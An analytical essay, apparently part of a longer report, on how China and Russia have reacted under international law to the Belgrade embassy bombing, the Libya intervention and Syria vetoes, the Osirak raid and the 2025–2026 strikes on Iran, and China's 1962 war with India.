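China did not believe the explanation. Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told Pickering that the Chinese government and people "cannot accept the conclusion that the bombing was a mistake", according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. Chinese state newspapers had already called the attack deliberate punishment for China's opposition to the war. Pickering's own account included details they could use to support this claim, since he admitted that the embassy's address was in the phone book and that many American diplomats must have visited. Dumbaugh adds that this was the only target in the campaign that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had selected.

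The United States admitted incompetence to rebut the much worse charge that it had bombed the embassy deliberately, so the admission deserves less weight than usual. But its account is specific and includes details that would have weakened a cover story, such as the ignored warning, so error remains the more likely explanation. China's disbelief still matters because governments respond to what they think happened.

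### What China claimed and what it did

The Security Council met at China's request before 4 a.m. New York time on 8 May. Qin called the bombing a violation of China's sovereignty, a breach of international conventions and "a crime of war", and said that China "reserved the right to take further measures", according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999). The Dutch ambassador argued that an accident could not be a violation of diplomatic immunity or an attack on China. Qin called this absurd, saying that the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not".

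Qin did not call the bombing an armed attack or claim a right of self-defence. China could have tried to argue self-defence, as the United States did in August 1998 when it fired missiles at targets in Afghanistan and Sudan after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa. The argument would have been harder for China, since the Belgrade embassy was on Yugoslav territory in the middle of a war and the attacker said it had hit the building by mistake.

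The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* lists four demands that China made on 10 May: an official public apology, a thorough investigation, a published report, and severe punishment of those responsible. China later demanded compensation as well. Also on 10 May, it suspended high-level military exchanges and the dialogue on human rights, and postponed consultations on arms control. Dumbaugh reports that it also stopped American warships from visiting Hong Kong and did not resume talks on joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). China seems to have had no legal duty to the United States to maintain any of these contacts, so suspending them was lawful retorsion.

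After the bombing, Chinese crowds stoned American missions, set fire to the consul-general's residence in Chengdu and trapped the American ambassador in the embassy for several days. Vice President Hu Jintao went on television to support lawful protest. American leaders began apologising on 8 May, but the Chinese government did not publicise the apologies until 11 May, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call until 14 May. Some Western press accounts concluded that the authorities had partly organised the protests.

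The two governments settled the money in three parts:

| Payment | Amount | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, for the dead and injured | $4.5 million | 30 July 1999 |
| United States, for the embassy | $28 million | 16 December 1999 |
| China, for damage to American missions | $2.87 million | 16 December 1999 |

The United States paid the $4.5 million in August, but its legal adviser called the payment "entirely voluntary", with no admission of liability and no value as a precedent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia*. The $28 million needed a vote in Congress, and China's payment depended on it. Both payments seem to have gone through. CCAS's *May 7 Marks the Anniversary of the "Mistaken" Targeting*, a short note from an Indian research centre, says that China received the $28 million and paid almost $3 million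 in return.

China described the same settlement differently. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reached Agreement on Compensation* (2000), its spokesman called the bombing an "internationally wrongful act" for which the United States bore state responsibility. The International Law Commission uses these terms in its work on state responsibility, under which a state that commits a wrongful act usually owes reparation. The two governments could agree on the sums because neither had to accept the other's account of why the United States was paying.

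China and the United States never agreed on punishment for the embassy bombing. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. China rejected this as inadequate, and American officials declared the matter closed.

### Whether a stronger China would respond the same way

China called the bombing a grave violation of its sovereignty and responded with protests, suspended talks and a demand for compensation. This response might suggest that Beijing's language is much stronger than its actions, and the next crisis seems to support that view. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, and the Chinese pilot was lost. China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days and demanded an apology. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) concludes that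 Jiang and the diplomats led the response, and that military leaders followed without using harsher rhetoric.

China could not have retaliated against the United States for the embassy bombing without risking a war that it would almost certainly have lost. In 1999 its economy was about a ninth the size of America's, and it wanted to join the WTO, which it did in 2001. A weak state's restraint is poor evidence that it thinks retaliation would be illegal. China now has an economy more than 60 per cent the size of America's and the world's largest navy by number of ships.

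The American claim of error also made a diplomatic settlement possible. The United States could apologise, investigate and pay compensation without defending the bombing, and China could accept the money while rejecting the explanation. If a government deliberately bombed a site in China and defended the attack as lawful, it could hardly apologise or punish the officers who planned it. China would also have a much stronger claim to have suffered an armed attack, because the target would be on its own territory.

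If a similar bombing happened today, China would probably repeat some of its 1999 response, including calling an emergency UN Security Council meeting, invoking sovereignty and suspending contacts. It also has far more ways to retaliate without force than it had then, such as restricting exports of the rare earth metals that foreign manufacturers need. It might use those first, but the Belgrade case gives little reason to expect it to limit itself to them.

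## The Libya intervention of 2011 and the reaction to it

On 17 March 2011 the Security Council authorised UN members to use force to protect Libyans from their own government. China and Russia could each have vetoed the resolution, but both abstained. Two days later a coalition that included the United States, Britain and France began bombing Libya, and NATO soon took command. By the end of October, rebels had overthrown and killed the country's leader, Muammar Qaddafi.

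China and Russia had objected that NATO intervened in Kosovo without a Security Council mandate. NATO had a mandate in Libya, so this time they objected to how NATO used it.

### What states agreed in 2005

The responsibility to protect was first proposed in a 2001 report by a commission that Canada sponsored. UN members adopted a narrower version in the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005). Under it, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states should help it do so, and should use diplomacy and humanitarian aid when people are in danger. If peaceful means are inadequate and a government is manifestly failing to protect its people, UN members are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, including under Chapter VII.

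Legally, this added little to the Council's existing powers and gave no state a right to act without the Council. It mattered politically because governments accepted that a massacre inside one country could be everyone's concern.

Before the summit, *China's Position Paper on UN Reforms* (Xinhua, 2005) called a massive humanitarian crisis a legitimate international concern. But it said any response had to follow the Charter strictly, respect the opinions of the country and the regional organisation concerned, and leave the decision to the Council. Liu (2009) went further in *Statement by Ambassador Liu Zhenmin*, telling the General Assembly on China's behalf that the responsibility to protect was a concept and not a rule of international law. He said that no state should stretch it beyond the four crimes or implement it unilaterally, and that it must not become another version of humanitarian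 intervention.

Russia was slightly more receptive to the responsibility to protect (RtoP). In *Statement at the July 2009 GA Debate on RtoP*, Margelov (2009) saw "enormous potential for change" in the idea, but said that any intervention should be exceptional and comply with the UN Charter. He also warned against applying the concept arbitrarily to particular countries.

China's condition that the opinion of the government concerned be respected is hard to apply, because it could rule out any effective response when that government is committing the crimes. The regional organisation's opinion is more useful, and China gave it as its reason for letting the Libya resolution pass.

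### Resolution 1973

An uprising against Qaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces attacked the protesters. On 26 February the UN Security Council passed resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo and referred Libya to the ICC. China and Russia both voted for it. On 12 March the Arab League called for a no-fly zone. Five days later Qaddafi's forces were closing in on Benghazi, the main rebel city, and the French foreign minister warned the Council that it might have only hours left to act.

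The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) contains the full text of resolution 1973. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council demanded a ceasefire, banned flights over Libya and tightened the sanctions. In the fourth paragraph, it authorised states "to take all necessary measures", the UN's usual phrase for permitting force, to protect civilians and populated areas "under threat of attack", but excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". States had to report what they did, but the resolution set no end date or criteria for deciding when a threat of attack was over.

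Western governments called the campaign the first use of the responsibility to protect, but the resolution mentions only the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population.

Ten members voted for the resolution, one more than the minimum, and none voted against. Brazil, Germany and India abstained along with China and Russia. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution, how, or within what limits. He would have preferred a simple call for a ceasefire. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, said that China always opposed force before peaceful means had run out, and that China's questions had also gone unanswered. China had "serious difficulty" with the text but did not block it, out of regard for the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union.

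The mention of the African Union is odd, because the AU had rejected foreign military intervention in Libya a week earlier. However, all three African members of the Council voted for the resolution.

Both governments therefore knew that the mandate had no clear limits when they allowed the resolution to pass. This weakens any claim that Western governments deceived them, although supporters of the resolution stressed that its sole aim was to protect civilians.

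### Putin and Medvedev disagree

Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, decided that Russia would abstain on the resolution. On 21 March Putin, who was prime minister, called it "defective and flawed" because it "allows for everything", and compared it to a medieval call to crusade, according to the BBC's *Medvedev rejects Putin 'crusade' remark over Libya*. Medvedev replied the same day that such language was unacceptable and could lead to a clash of civilisations. According to Interfax's *Expressions like "crusades" unacceptable with respect to situation in Libya* (2011), he added that the resolution was not wrong and broadly reflected Russia's understanding of the situation, so he had instructed the Foreign Ministry not to veto it.

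If Putin was right that the resolution allowed everything, NATO could hardly have exceeded it. Medvedev considered the text acceptable, so he could complain that Western governments had misused it, and by May he was doing so. He said in Interfax's *Russia will not support UN resolution on Syria if it is similar* that Resolutions 1970 and 1973 had been "trampled upon". Russia's later objections mostly follow Medvedev's complaint, which is the better legal argument but makes the decision to abstain look naive.

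### From Benghazi to the fall of Qaddafi

The first air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi and were plainly within the mandate. The campaign then continued for seven months. NATO bombed government forces and command centres across the country, and France dropped weapons to the rebels. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. Tripoli, the capital, fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit Qaddafi's convoy as it fled the city of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him. NATO ended its operation eleven days later.

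In October, Churkin gave the Security Council a list of Russia's complaints, which is repeated in a blog post, Fact Drop's *Oct 6 2011* (2011). He said the demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war, the no-fly zone into bombardment, and the arms embargo into a blockade that kept out even humanitarian supplies. China was less specific and did not name Libya. In July it told the General Assembly that nobody should pursue regime change or join a civil war in the name of protecting civilians, and that states must carry out Council resolutions strictly and not interpret them liberally, according to an unofficial transcript, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *General Assembly Debate Statement* (2011).

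Western governments replied that the wording allowed the campaign, because the Council had authorised every measure necessary to protect civilians and had ruled out only an occupation force. They argued that destroying the tanks and headquarters of Qaddafi's army helped to protect people in the towns it was attacking. The fourth paragraph of the resolution also applied "notwithstanding" the arms embargo, and the United States and Britain argued that this could permit them to arm the rebels.

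This answers much of Churkin's list. For example, a separate paragraph of the resolution authorised force to protect civilians whether or not Libyan aircraft were flying, so the bombing did not depend on the no-fly zone. The reply is weaker for the last months of the war. The Council had also called for a ceasefire and for dialogue leading to political reform, which is hard to reconcile with helping one side to win. When the rebels besieged Sirte, the civilians there needed protection from the rebels as well.

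Some supporters of the resolution questioned Qaddafi's right to govern even on the night of the vote. Lyall Grant said for Britain that the regime had "lost all legitimacy" (*United Nations Security Council resolution on Libya No-Fly Zone has been approved*). China and Russia's 2016 clause against regime change depends on whether a government is legitimate.

### The vetoes on Syria

On 4 October 2011 China and Russia vetoed a European draft resolution threatening sanctions against Syria, where the government's crackdown on protesters had killed nearly 3,000 people by the UN's estimate. Medvedev said the sponsors had refused to rule out foreign military interference, which meant they were "not excluding a repetition of the Libyan scenario" (*Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria*, The Moscow Times, 2011).

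One objection to this explanation is that the draft did not authorise force, and Russia could have vetoed any later resolution that did. But Medvedev had some reason to worry. The Security Council had authorised force in Libya only nineteen days after imposing sanctions, and over Kosovo some NATO governments had relied on resolutions that did not authorise force.

The next veto, in February 2012, is harder to explain by fear of another NATO campaign, because the draft resolution on Syria specified that nothing in it authorised military measures under Article 42. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia vetoed it. China had cited the Arab League's wishes over Libya, but the League's support for this draft did not prevent a Chinese veto. The draft did endorse an Arab League plan under which Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would hand power to his deputy, so the objection to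 regime change still applied.

Although China blocked some measures on Syria, Stuenkel (2015) points out in *Responsible Protection* that it supported resolutions on UN observers, the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons and access for humanitarian aid.

### Brazilian and Chinese proposals

In November 2011 Brazil proposed "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would set stricter conditions for military action and monitor the states that carried it out. Ruan Zongze, vice-president of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's think tank, responded with "responsible protection" in China Daily's *UN-authorized humanitarian intervention should seek to protect innocent civilians* (2012). Ruan set six conditions:

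1. The intervention must protect civilians and regional stability, and not a political faction or armed force.
2. Only the Security Council may authorise it.
3. Diplomatic and political means must have run out before anyone uses force.
4. The aim must be to prevent or relieve a humanitarian disaster, and not to overthrow a government.
5. Outside states must support reconstruction afterwards.
6. The UN must monitor the operation, evaluate it and hold those responsible to account.

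The second and third conditions restate what China had said before 2011. The first and fourth would have prohibited much of what NATO did after Benghazi was safe, and the sixth addresses Churkin's question about limits. In proposing these conditions, Ruan also conceded that the Council may sometimes authorise force to protect people from their own government. But Stuenkel calls the initiative only semi-official, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a vote.

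### Did Libya change their position?

One explanation of the vetoes is that China and Russia had been coming to accept the responsibility to protect until NATO's conduct in Libya discouraged them. Their votes give this some support, since both countries voted for sanctions on Libya and then let a resolution authorising force pass. At the time, Trenin (2011), in *Resetting on the Libyan Front*, took Russia's abstention as a sign that its foreign policy was changing as relations with the United States improved. China's insistence that states interpret Council resolutions strictly also seems to have been a response to Libya, since Liu had warned in 2009 about broad readings of the responsibility to protect, not of resolutions.

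The other explanation is that Libya gave China and Russia a good reason for a position they already held. The main evidence is that both had insisted on the Charter, exceptional use and a narrow reading well before the intervention. *China and the Responsibility to Protect* (Teitt, December 2008) described Beijing as "persistently averse to non-consensual force" and reluctant to apply sanctions. In the same year, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Zimbabwe. The journal *Russia in Global Affairs* says that Russia had no interests there and cast its veto on principle.

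The second explanation fits China and Russia's legal position better, and the vote on Libya looks like the exception. Qaddafi had few friends, the Arab League wanted action, and Medvedev wanted good relations with Western governments. The intervention probably changed how China and Russia later voted, by making an abstention look dangerous, but they still held that only the Council may authorise such force.

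*China and the responsibility to protect*, a study of Chinese policy on Darfur, Libya and Syria, argues that Beijing tried to limit the responsibility to protect because it saw the doctrine as a threat to its own regime, but took part in the debate because it wanted the status of a responsible power. This is another possible explanation, and it would account for both the continuity and the occasional flexibility of Chinese policy.

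### Force in the name of protecting people

Russia's language has become harsher. In a July 2025 debate it called the Libya campaign an "act of aggression against a sovereign state" and the responsibility to protect a tool of Western interference, according to Inter Press Service's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025). A charge of aggression is hard to sustain against a campaign that the Council had authorised, at least for its first weeks. The United States also attacked the doctrine in the same debate, saying that it "opens the door to selective, politicized action". Most speakers at the Assembly's July 2026 debate still supported the responsibility to protect, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026).

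If a government bombed a foreign AI laboratory and said it was protecting humanity from a catastrophe, it could not rely on the 2005 text, because a dangerous technology is not one of the four crimes. China has repeatedly opposed extending that list. Beijing and Moscow would also object, as they did over Kosovo, that the Security Council had not authorised the attack. After Libya, they would be unlikely to let a resolution pass unless it specified the targets, purpose and end date, and they would suspect that the real aim was to weaken a rival or its government.

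China and Russia are less strict about their own wars. According to a transcript from the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, Russia said in the July 2011 debate that military intervention must be the exception, but it also defended its 2008 war with Georgia. It cited the need to protect civilians there and gave self-defence as its legal ground.

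## The strikes on Iran's nuclear program, 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 they attacked the country again on a much larger scale. These attacks and Israel's smaller air raid on Iraq in 1981 are the closest precedents for using force to stop a state from acquiring a technology. Beijing and Moscow objected each time. They gave their fullest legal reasons in 1981, so those objections are the best guide to how they interpret the law.

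### Osirak and Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that France had helped to build near Baghdad, killing several Iraqis and a French technician. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence, arguing that Iraq would secretly make a nuclear bomb within three to five years. Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and promised not to build them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited Iraq in January and accounted for all its nuclear material.

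China's representative, Mi Guojun, called the raid "naked aggression". According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Mi said that Israel's argument would leave it free to bomb "any factory or nuclear reactor" in any country it imagined to be working against it. Mi called this "out-and-out gangster logic" and predicted chaos if every country did the same.

That afternoon, at the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981), the Soviet representative, Oleg Troyanovsky, compared Israel's "doctrine of preventive war" to the arguments of an unnamed state in the 1930s, evidently Nazi Germany. He also disputed the facts, saying that the reactor was under inspection and not meant for weapons. In *Letter dated 11 June 1981*, Troyanovsky (1981) circulated a Soviet statement that asked what Washington would say if someone destroyed nuclear facilities in Israel.

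Neither of them discussed what a state may do when an attack really is imminent, but Ireland's representative did. Israel had argued that self-defence must extend to imminent attacks because modern weapons are so destructive. Ireland replied that Israel's claim went well beyond that, since it depended on predicting that Iraq would build a bomb and would then use it whatever the consequences for itself and other Arabs. Ireland said the same reasoning would allow Iraq to bomb Israel, which many people believed already had nuclear weapons.

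In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts", and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also recognised every state's "inalienable sovereign right" to programs of "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes, consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Council's voting record for *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* shows a vote of fifteen to none, with China, the Soviet Union and the United States all in favour. The Soviet Union had asked for mandatory sanctions under Chapter VII, but the Council did not impose them.

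The American vote makes the resolution unusually strong evidence against preventive force, because Israel's closest ally agreed that the raid was illegal. The United States said at the time that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient reason to attack it.

### What Israel and the United States argued in June 2025

Iran had also joined the NPT, but its record was much worse than Iraq's. According to *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith 2025), American intelligence reports suggested early in 2025 that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapon-usable material within days. They also concluded that Iran was at least a year from fitting that material into a ballistic warhead and had not decided to build a weapon. Galbraith also reports that on 12 June, before the attack, the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed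 to meet its obligations on undeclared nuclear material and activities.

Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear and military sites and killing commanders and scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed within days.

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, told the Security Council that the threat from Iran was "existential and imminent", according to L'Orient Today. In its letter, Israel called the operation a last resort to thwart "imminent Iranian attacks" and "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". It also said it was in an "ongoing armed conflict" with Iran, citing Iran's missile attacks of 2024.

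The phrase about a last window echoes the causal test of imminence, but Israel was describing its last chance to stop Iran from *acquiring* a weapon, not from using one. The test also requires an intent to attack, and American intelligence assessed that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Israel might have answered that Iran's leaders had called for its destruction for decades and had fired hundreds of missiles at it the year before. That record of hostility was much stronger than any Israel could cite against Iraq in 1981, and it explains why at least one legal scholar thought the June strikes met the test, though most disagreed.

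In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), the US Mission to the United Nations claimed that the United States had acted in collective self-defence of Israel and said the objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It cited more than four decades of Iranian attacks and the threat from a "potential nuclear device", but never called an Iranian attack imminent. Galbraith points out that the claim of collective self-defence fails if Israel was not itself acting in lawful self-defence.

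At the Council's meeting on 22 June, seven states, including China and Russia, questioned or rejected the legality of the American bombing, and only Israel clearly supported it.

### The war of 2026

The attack of 28 February 2026 came while Oman was mediating talks between Iran and the United States. It killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American forces.

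The American legal case was now much broader. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), the United States claimed to be defending itself as well as Israel, and described the campaign as the "latest stage" of an ongoing armed conflict. It listed Iranian conduct going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, and argued that any analysis of imminence had to take account of these "decades". It said Iran was building more missiles to shield the rebuilding of its nuclear program, and had refused to negotiate in good faith. Israel sent its own letter the same day. According to Meletis (2026), it invoked Article 51 and the need to remove a threat to Israel's existence.

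Most international lawyers were unconvinced. Decades of hostility may be evidence of what a government would like to do, but they do not show that it is about to act. In *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026), the British research institute Chatham House saw no sign of an imminent Iranian attack on American forces and treated the operation as preventive. Israel had planned it for months, and Iran was five to ten years away from a missile that could reach the United States. Chatham House also ruled out what it calls a "pre-emptive" war, in which both sides expect to fight and one strikes first to help it win.

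The claim of an ongoing conflict was an attempt to avoid the problem of imminence, since a state already at war does not need a new attack before it fires again. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), written for the American online law journal Just Security by a contributor who had helped to draft earlier letters of this kind, rebuts the claim. The existence of an armed conflict determines whether the laws of war apply to the fighting, but not whether a state was entitled to start it. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's invasion lawful. In any case, the American defence secretary had said in June 2025 that the strikes led to a ceasefire and "the end of the 12-day war".

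A better version of the argument for Israel is that Iran's original attack had perhaps never stopped, because Iran was still arming groups that fought Israel, carrying out cyberattacks and rebuilding its missile and nuclear programs. Some lawyers had accepted a similar argument for the strikes of June 2025. Their paper *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026) sets out the argument for the 2026 strikes but finds it harder to accept, because ceasefires had ended or sharply reduced the fighting on every front and the earlier bombing had set the nuclear program back.

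The United States also had trouble showing that force was necessary. The Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

Many Western governments avoided the legal question. Canada and Australia supported the strikes, and Germany's chancellor said it was not the time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister accepted that the operation did not comply with international norms but called it "justified for global security", which is close to the independent commission's verdict on Kosovo. The more serious argument behind such statements is that the law is too demanding if it makes a threatened state wait for a paralysed Security Council. Just Security's contributors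 call this a revival of the nineteenth-century "right of self-preservation" and warn that any state could abuse it. China and Russia have an additional reason to oppose this argument, because their own vetoes can paralyse the Council.

### What Beijing and Moscow said

On the day of the attack, China and Russia jointly requested an emergency meeting of the Council, citing "the unprovoked and reckless act of military aggression" by the United States and Israel. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, quotes the request in *Emergency Meeting on the Military Escalation in the Middle East* (2026).

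Their ambassadors sounded less alike at the meeting. Russia's Vassily Nebenzia called the strikes "yet another unprovoked act of armed aggression" and said they violated the UN Charter, according to UN News' *Iran strikes 'squandered a chance for diplomacy'*. He also called them a betrayal of diplomacy.

China's ambassador, Fu (2026), in *Remarks on the Situation in the Middle East*, said that the United States and Israel had "brazenly launched military strikes", and found it shocking that they had done so during negotiations. But Fu did not use the word "aggression", mention self-defence, or directly call the strikes illegal. Fu said that China "opposes and condemns the use or threat of force in international relations", but stated this as a general principle without making a finding about the strikes. Fu also asked for respect for the sovereignty of Iran "and other regional countries",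 and Iran was bombing several of those countries that day.

The difference probably reflects diplomacy more than law, since China had already endorsed the word "aggression" in the joint request. Beijing has close ties with the Gulf states and was expecting a visit from Trump. Its language hardened within days. By 3 March, according to *World needs intl law, not law of jungle* (Tian, 2026), China held that the attack and the killing of Khamenei seriously violated Iran's sovereignty and trampled on the principles of the Charter. In their joint statement of May 2026, Xi and Putin called the strikes illegal.

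In October, Premier Li Qiang met Iran's first vice president in Tajikistan and called the strikes "blatant aggression", according to Hilotin's *'Blatant aggression'* in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News. The quotation comes from Iran's state news agency, which had good reason to choose the strongest version of what Li said. Even if it is exact, it added little to China's legal position after May. But it gave that position more senior backing, because the premier had now said in person something close to what China's diplomats had written in a request for a meeting.

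Li reportedly objected that the strikes came during negotiations and without the Security Council's approval. Attacking during talks is good evidence that force was unnecessary. The lack of approval matters only if the self-defence claim fails, since a state does not need approval to defend itself. Li evidently thought the claim failed, but the report does not include a reason.

### Votes, a veto and support for Iran

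China and Russia did not protect Iran from every resolution. Neither vetoed *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, which the UN Security Council adopted on 11 March, on Iran's missile and drone attacks against its Arab neighbours. The resolution condemned the attacks as "egregious" and affirmed the right of self-defence against Iran's "deplorable armed attacks", according to the Center for Israel Education (2026).

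Letting this resolution pass was consistent with calling Iran the victim of aggression. A state under attack may use force against its attackers, but not against other countries. Iran said it was aiming at American bases. Bahrain replied that Iran had deliberately hit civilian facilities with missiles and drones, and that Bahrain was not a party to any conflict. Kuwait said it had not let anyone use its territory for attacks.

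China and Russia did veto another resolution, which would have encouraged states to deter interference with shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed. UN Press' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026) mentions the veto in its account of a later meeting, which followed renewed American and Iranian strikes in late June. China and Russia may have vetoed the resolution because they regretted letting a vague mandate through on Libya, and "deter" could mean anything from escorting tankers to sinking Iranian boats. Another possible reason is that closing the strait was Iran's best means of pressuring the United States, and they did not want to help remove it.

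At the later meeting Russia said that Iran had the right to self-defence "like any other UN Member State". It blamed the escalation on American and Israeli aggression and regretted that "our Arab friends" were caught in the exchange of strikes. It apparently did not say whether Iran's right covered attacks on those states. China said only that force could not solve the problem and that dialogue was the right choice.

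If Iran was the victim of an armed attack, as Russia's position implies, other states could lawfully have fought on its side at its request. Neither China nor Russia did. According to Hilotin, China gave Iran political, diplomatic and economic backing but did not intervene militarily. It was already Iran's most important economic partner and a major buyer of its oil. Russia's 2025 partnership treaty with Iran bars each country from helping an aggressor against the other but does not require either to defend the other. At the same meeting, Latvia said that Iran had armed Russia for its war against Ukraine.

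### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts. A drone strike in Bahrain damaged a third, possibly by hitting something nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and service was still disrupted ten days later. Iranian state television said the purpose was to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities.

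This explanation is close to an admission of illegality, because an attacker has to establish what a target is for before hitting it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the law of armed conflict, which applies to both sides whoever started the war. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian. A centre that runs military AI systems or stores intelligence would qualify, but one that trained a model before the war would not, unless it was still in military use or about to be. No public evidence showed that any of Iran's enemies was using these centres.

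Many data centres serve both military and civilian users, and governments disagree about how the law applies to attacks on them. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes an indivisible building a military objective as a whole, so the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross would require the attacker to count that damage when judging whether the expected harm is excessive, and to look for a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation against only the military servers.

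All of this concerns how a state may fight. Whether Iran could use force on Emirati or Bahraini territory at all is a separate question. China and Russia came closest to answering it when they let Resolution 2817 pass, but that resolution dealt with Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in general. China called on all parties to avoid "attacks on civilian facilities" the day before the drones hit the data centres, and the UN's account of the summer meeting mentions no remark by either country about those strikes.

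### Preventive force and anticipatory self-defence

In 1981 both governments rejected the doctrine of preventive force. Mi's objection would have applied even if Iraq had been planning a bomb, because it was about who gets to decide that a foreign factory is dangerous. Neither government has since withdrawn its position, and their condemnation of the attacks on Iran is consistent with it.

Russia and China have said much less about anticipatory self-defence. Nebenzia's word "unprovoked" and the complaint that the attackers struck during negotiations are both denials of the facts on which a self-defence claim would depend. Neither indicates what Russia or China would say about a state that had real evidence of an attack planned for the next morning. Taken literally, Fu's condemnation of all force would rule out force even then, but it would also rule out ordinary self-defence, which China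 accepts. The 2025 declaration exempts self-defence but does not specify when the right begins.

Tian Shichen, who heads the Global Governance Institution, made a more precise argument in China Daily, a state newspaper that printed it as a personal opinion. Tian begins with the text of Article 51 and finds that Iran had not attacked the United States, which on the strict reading is enough to rule out self-defense. Tian still applies the *Caroline* test, finds no instant and overwhelming necessity, and only then rejects "preventive self-defense" as a theory without general acceptance. This may be a second argument in case the first fails, or it may mean that Tian would allow force against a truly imminent attack. Tian also insists that states must not pick and choose among the rules, but criticizes only European governments and American allies for doing so. The article credits Russia for calling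 the strikes armed aggression and does not mention Ukraine.

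## China's wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979

China attacked Indian positions in the Himalayas on 20 October 1962 and invaded northern Vietnam on 17 February 1979. Each war lasted about a month and ended after Beijing announced a withdrawal. China says that the other side struck first in both wars and calls its own attacks self-defensive counterattacks. It therefore does not claim the right to preventive force that it denied Israel in 1981.

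### The border war with India

China and India had never agreed on where their border ran. In the east, India relied on the McMahon Line, a British boundary. China called the line illegal and claimed more than 90,000 square kilometres south of it. In the west, both countries claimed Aksai Chin, a high desert where China had built a road to Tibet. India sent patrols into the disputed areas and set up small posts there, an approach that became known as the forward policy.

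China protested many times. In one note, it said that its guards had waved their arms and shouted at advancing Indian troops before resorting to self-defence, and that China had shown "the greatest forbearance and self-restraint". China also said it had offered talks three times in the three months before the war. India refused to negotiate until China withdrew from the disputed land.

China's main official justification for the 1962 war is *The Sino-Indian Boundary Question* (1962), a government statement of 24 October. In it, China accused India of setting up scores of strongpoints on Chinese soil and of ordering its army on 12 October to "free" the frontier of Chinese troops. China also said that Indian forces had begun "a massive general offensive" in both sectors on 20 October, so its guards "had no choice but to strike back in self-defence".

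India gave the opposite account in a note reproduced by Arpi (2010), describing Chinese probing attacks on 20 September and 10 October, followed by an all-out offensive along the entire boundary. It called Beijing's claims of peaceful intent "sheer hypocrisy".

India's account of 20 October is more credible than China's. *Mao Zedong's Art of 1962 War*, published by the Indian military research centre CLAWS, describes a Chinese offensive that began in both sectors at about five in the morning. It also quotes Mao Zedong, China's leader, as saying that since Nehru, the Indian prime minister, insisted on a fight, "for us not to fight with him would not be friendly enough". The remark suggests that Mao had decided to start a war and was not reacting to an offensive already under way.

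After the first few days of fighting, China proposed that both armies withdraw 20 kilometres from the line of actual control and that the two prime ministers meet. The governments disagreed on which line that was. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Explanation to Burma about the Line of Actual Control* (1962) identifies it as essentially the line of 7 November 1959. India wanted China to restore the positions of 8 September 1962 first, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

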